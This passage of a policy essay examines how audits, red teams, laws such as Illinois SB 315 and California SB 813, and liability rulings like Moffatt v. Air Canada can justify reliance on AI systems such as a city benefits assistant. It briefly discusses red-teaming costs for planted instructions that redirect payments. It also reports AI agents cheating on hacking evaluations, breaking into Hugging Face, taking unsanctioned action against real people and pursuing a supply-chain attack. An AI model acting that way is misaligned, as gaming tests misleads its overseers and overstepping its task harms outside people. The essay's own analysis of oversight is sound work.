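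Some harms happen within minutes, and Clymer and colleagues leave these as an open problem. The benefits office faces this kind of harm because a thief who gets one planted instruction past its assistant receives the money the same day, and patching the model later won't recover it.

The office can estimate how much effort a thief will make much better than anyone can estimate a terrorist's, because a thief compares his time with his takings. Suppose the office gives a red team a copy of the assistant with invented claimants, and the team needs 40 hours to redirect its first $600 payment. If the method works only once, a thief would earn $15 an hour and could earn more elsewhere. If it works on 200 claims before anyone notices, he would earn $3,000 an hour. Doubling the time needed to find the method would still leave him $1,500 an hour. If software stopped all payments to new accounts after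 the third one in a day, until a clerk had phoned those claimants, he would get at most $1,800, or $45 an hour. The red team should therefore keep going after its first success and record how many payments it can redirect before someone stops it.

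## Who does the checking, and when others may rely on it

Neither the claimant who asks the benefits assistant about a weekend job nor the clerk can run 2,000 test claims or hire a red team. The city can use its own claims to test the assistant, but it cannot see how the developer protects the model from theft or how long the safeguards hold out against a skilled attacker. All three depend on someone else's check for at least part of their evidence, as diners depend on restaurant inspectors.

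### What a second-hand check needs

Someone else's check supports reliance only if a bad system would probably have failed it. Relying parties have good reason to think so when:

- the checker is competent and gains nothing from a favourable result
- the checker had enough access to find the faults that matter
- the checker examined the version now in use, in the setting where people use it
- the checker published enough for others to find mistakes in the work
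- someone pays if the claim proves false

Strength on one point doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, an honest expert who tested last year's model can tell the city little about this year's. Payment differs from the other points because it gives people a reason to be careful before they make a claim and may compensate those who relied on the claim.

### What the existing arrangements check

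By December 2026, governments and developers had set up or promised several kinds of outside checks on AI systems, but few of them cover how well a system does its everyday work.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Performance and resistance to misuse, though mostly by the developer itself |
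| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Paperwork for most models; also resistance to misuse for the most capable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; yearly audits start in 2028 | Whether a developer follows its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria for auditors due by January 1, 2028 | Internal controls, if a company chooses an audit |
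| California AB 1405 | Signed; register due by January 1, 2029 | Nothing about systems, since it lists auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 | Controls against misuse and against agents that exceed their task |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Possibly both conditions, depending on the terms |
| Government institutes | Testing under way, mostly by agreement with developers | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and the conduct of agents |

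The EU's duties on high-risk systems come closest to what the benefits office needs. If the city were in the EU, its assistant would probably count as high-risk, because the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The developer would have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and state that level of accuracy in the instructions. It would also have to describe known risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and make the system resist outsiders who try to alter its use or output. The city would have to tell claimants that it was using the system to help decide their claims.

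But the Act sets no figure for appropriate accuracy, and for benefits decisions the developer assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The EU has also postponed these duties, originally due in August 2026, in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, so they do not yet protect European claimants.

Audits in Illinois will mainly cover catastrophic risks, so an auditor would not look for an increase in wrong rent decisions. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, each must publish a safety framework that covers subjects including thresholds for catastrophic risk, mitigations, protection of the model's weights and outside evaluations.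 An auditor checks every year whether the developer complies with its framework. Because the law requires these subjects, a developer can't publish an empty framework, but it could set lax thresholds and pass the audit by keeping to them. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives weapons and cyber attacks as examples of the risks covered.

California's bill moved further from testing systems as it progressed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in an earlier draft, a "covered" audit would have assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final law, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a procedure for measuring accuracy without finding out how accurate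 the product is, and a city that wants p, the probability that a draft is right, won't find it in the audit report. Confirming the procedure still has some value, because a company without one is unlikely to know its error rate.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

California lets the company under audit pay the auditor. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated auditor may charge reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The auditor must also be free of the company's control, and the state will have procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. These rules prevent the most obvious bribes, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to pass the company.

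A calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose 80% of the assistants on the market are sound. A strict auditor passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. An auditor eager to please passes 99% of the sound ones and 80% of the others. An assistant that passes the strict audit is sound with a probability of

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%

The same calculation for the eager auditor gives 83%, barely above the city's estimate before it read the report. A failing result from either auditor is informative, since even the eager auditor rarely fails a sound product.

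Paid auditors can do much better if the client doesn't choose them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got an auditor who was assigned at random and paid from a common pool, and others rechecked part of the auditor's work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI developer, but the incentives are the same. The weakness is in who selects and pays the auditor, so a legislature could fix it and still keep private audits. SB 813 does not go that far, and it lets companies go without an audit.

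Even an independent auditor needs a standard to measure against. While Illinois was debating its bill, the industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. His answer shows that companies can find an auditor, but not that two auditors would reach the same verdict. TechNet's complaint is strongest where an auditor has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. Checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised is much closer to the routine work of accountants.

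The White House accord has the same problem, but worse. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

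According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. This might be useful if they help write the standards, but they would then partly be judging their own work. Until the auditors report, the accord gives people relying on a model no new evidence about it.

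### Access, versions and settings

An auditor who can use only the public product will miss many faults. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, and the failings that led the company to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra appeared before any customer had the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

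Embedded evaluators could look at unreleased models, training and internal use, which is more than most outsiders see. But evaluators who need a company's permission to stay may become reluctant to criticise it. The arrangement's value depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish without the company's consent, and whether the public learns if the company sends them away. No law obliges either company to embed evaluators, so a customer should give the pledge little weight until the evaluators publish findings.

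Government institutes are more independent, because developers don't pay them. OpenAI has also given the AI Security Institute (AISI) models that don't refuse requests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An outsider who saw only the scores, and not the model's full work, could have mistaken cheating for skill. However, AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so a developer could withhold the model that most needs testing.

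Some checkers have or will have a legal right of access. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are strongest for the most capable models, whose developers must test them against attacks. Illinois law sets rules for auditors' access, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

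Access to the wrong version is of limited use. If a developer releases a new model every two months and an auditor tests one of them each year, the tested model is the newest one for only two months in twelve. Illinois's audits avoid part of this problem by examining how a company works, which changes more slowly than its models, but they provide less evidence about any one model. Developers will also have to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially changed model, but they write that report themselves.

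Test results also depend on how testers run the model. AISI found that allowing agents more computing power changed their measured ability. A misuser with more computing power than the testers used may therefore get the model to do more than it did in their tests.

An outside test of a model can't cover the whole benefits assistant, because only the city has the assistant's instructions, case files and clerks. The city can reasonably accept an outsider's finding about how many hours a jailbreak takes, since measuring that takes skills and access the city lacks, and use its own benefit claims to measure how often the drafts are wrong. The claimant then depends on the city's test, so she needs someone outside the benefits office, such as a public auditor, to check that the city ran it properly and included people like her.

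### Secrets and scrutiny

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carson, Luong and Seifert argue that developers disclose selectively, and point out that the companies that promote transparency also control what outsiders can learn about their models. Safeguards give developers an especially good excuse for withholding details, because others could use a full account of how a red team beat a classifier to beat it themselves. Without those details, outsiders may be unable to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

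Most of the information a critic needs is less dangerous to publish than the attack itself. A developer can publish what it claims, whom the safeguards should stop, how many people attacked them, for how long, and how often the attacks succeeded. It can give the working jailbreak to a regulator and withhold it from everyone else until the developer has a patch. AISI publishes attack times in roughly this way.

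Illinois will use a similar split. Developers will publish redacted summaries of their audits and send the full reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In California, a designated auditor that redacts its annual report must describe and justify what it left out, and keep the original for five years. A relying party still has to trust the official who reads the full version, but that is easier than trusting the developer alone because the official isn't selling the product.

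Secrecy about the criteria is much harder to defend. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government had not published the framework for these reviews. A coalition asked the government to publish it in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee the government.

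The coalition has the better case. Customers learn almost nothing from hearing that a model has passed a review if they don't know what subjects the review covers or what counts as passing. A customer might assume that the reviewers tested whether the model follows planted instructions, when they checked only whether it could find flaws in power stations' software. The exact test questions may still need to stay secret so that developers can't train models on them.

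A checker's openness about its own failures is also evidence of how far others can trust it. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply chain attack, which involves tampering with software that others install. The incident counts against the institute's precautions, but its disclosure is a reason to believe the institute's other reports, because a body that hid its mistakes would have left this one out.

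### When the claim proves false

When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, he had no auditor to consult, but he had a screenshot of the answer and could bring a small claim to a tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss because he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

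The decision moved a loss of about 650 Canadian dollars from the person who relied on the chatbot to the company that could have tested it. This affects later customers because it changes how much the airline can save by testing. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers a year that each cost a customer $650, and better testing for $20,000 would prevent them all. The customers would save $65,000. If they have no claim, the airline has no financial reason to test. If one customer in 50 recovers the money, testing saves the airline $1,300, far less than the $20,000 it costs. The airline comes out ahead only if at least 31 customers in 100 would otherwise recover their losses.

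Most people won't go to a tribunal over $650, and some never learn that the answer was wrong. A ruling like this therefore offers little protection against many small losses unless customers can combine their claims or a regulator acts for them. It also offers little protection against losses that money cannot undo. For example, a claimant might lose her flat months before compensation arrives. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning would apply to most companies that put a chatbot on their website.

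A contract can make payment more certain. If a vendor charges the city $25 a claim and promises to pay $1,900 for each wrong decision, it loses money once more than about 1.3% of decisions are wrong, even before its other costs. The offer is therefore evidence that the vendor expects a lower error rate. Vendors seldom give customers such evidence. Carson and colleagues observe that AI companies market their products as authoritative while legally disclaiming responsibility for the products' failures.

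Illinois makes developers pay the state instead. From January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin, developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. This gives customers some reason to believe those statements. CBS News reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, that penalties can be up to $3 million per violation, and that lawmakers amended the law to say it gives private citizens no right to sue. For any company subject to the law's heaviest duties, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but neither these fines nor the Illinois penalties go to the people who relied on a false claim.

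An early draft of California's SB 813 gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The final law is right to go no further, because immunity would have ended developers' liability for the products people were most encouraged to rely on, and victims could not have recovered damages from the developer when an auditor made a mistake.

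### What a certificate can do to its readers

People may rely on a certified system more than its audit justifies. A purchasing officer who sees that a developer has passed its Illinois audit may conclude that the product works. The danger is greater when the certificate replaces other checks. Suppose the benefits office learns that its assistant is certified and stops having clerks check the drafts. With the figures used earlier, the office's gain falls from $75 a claim to $60, or by $750,000 a year, and twice as many wrong decisions reach claimants, although the assistant is as good as it was before.

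How often this would happen is uncertain. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, a model's stated accuracy only slightly changed how often people agreed with it, so a label may have little effect on how laypeople use a system. An organisation may react more strongly, because a certificate can decide what it buys and protect the person who made the purchase from blame.

Without certificates, buyers would judge by the brand, the price and the polish of the interface, which are worse evidence than a competent audit. A better option is to limit what a certificate appears to promise. A certificate for the benefits assistant could state the version, the date, the kinds of claim tested and the error rate for each, how many hours a red team needed to redirect a payment, and which changes would make the result out of date. It should also state what nobody tested, such as appeals.

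California's law requires the state to publish a disclaimer that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system. The disclaimer will appear on a government agency's website, where a claimant is unlikely to see it. She would learn more from a decision letter stating that software drafted the letter, how often such drafts are wrong for people with two jobs, and whom to call if hers is wrong.
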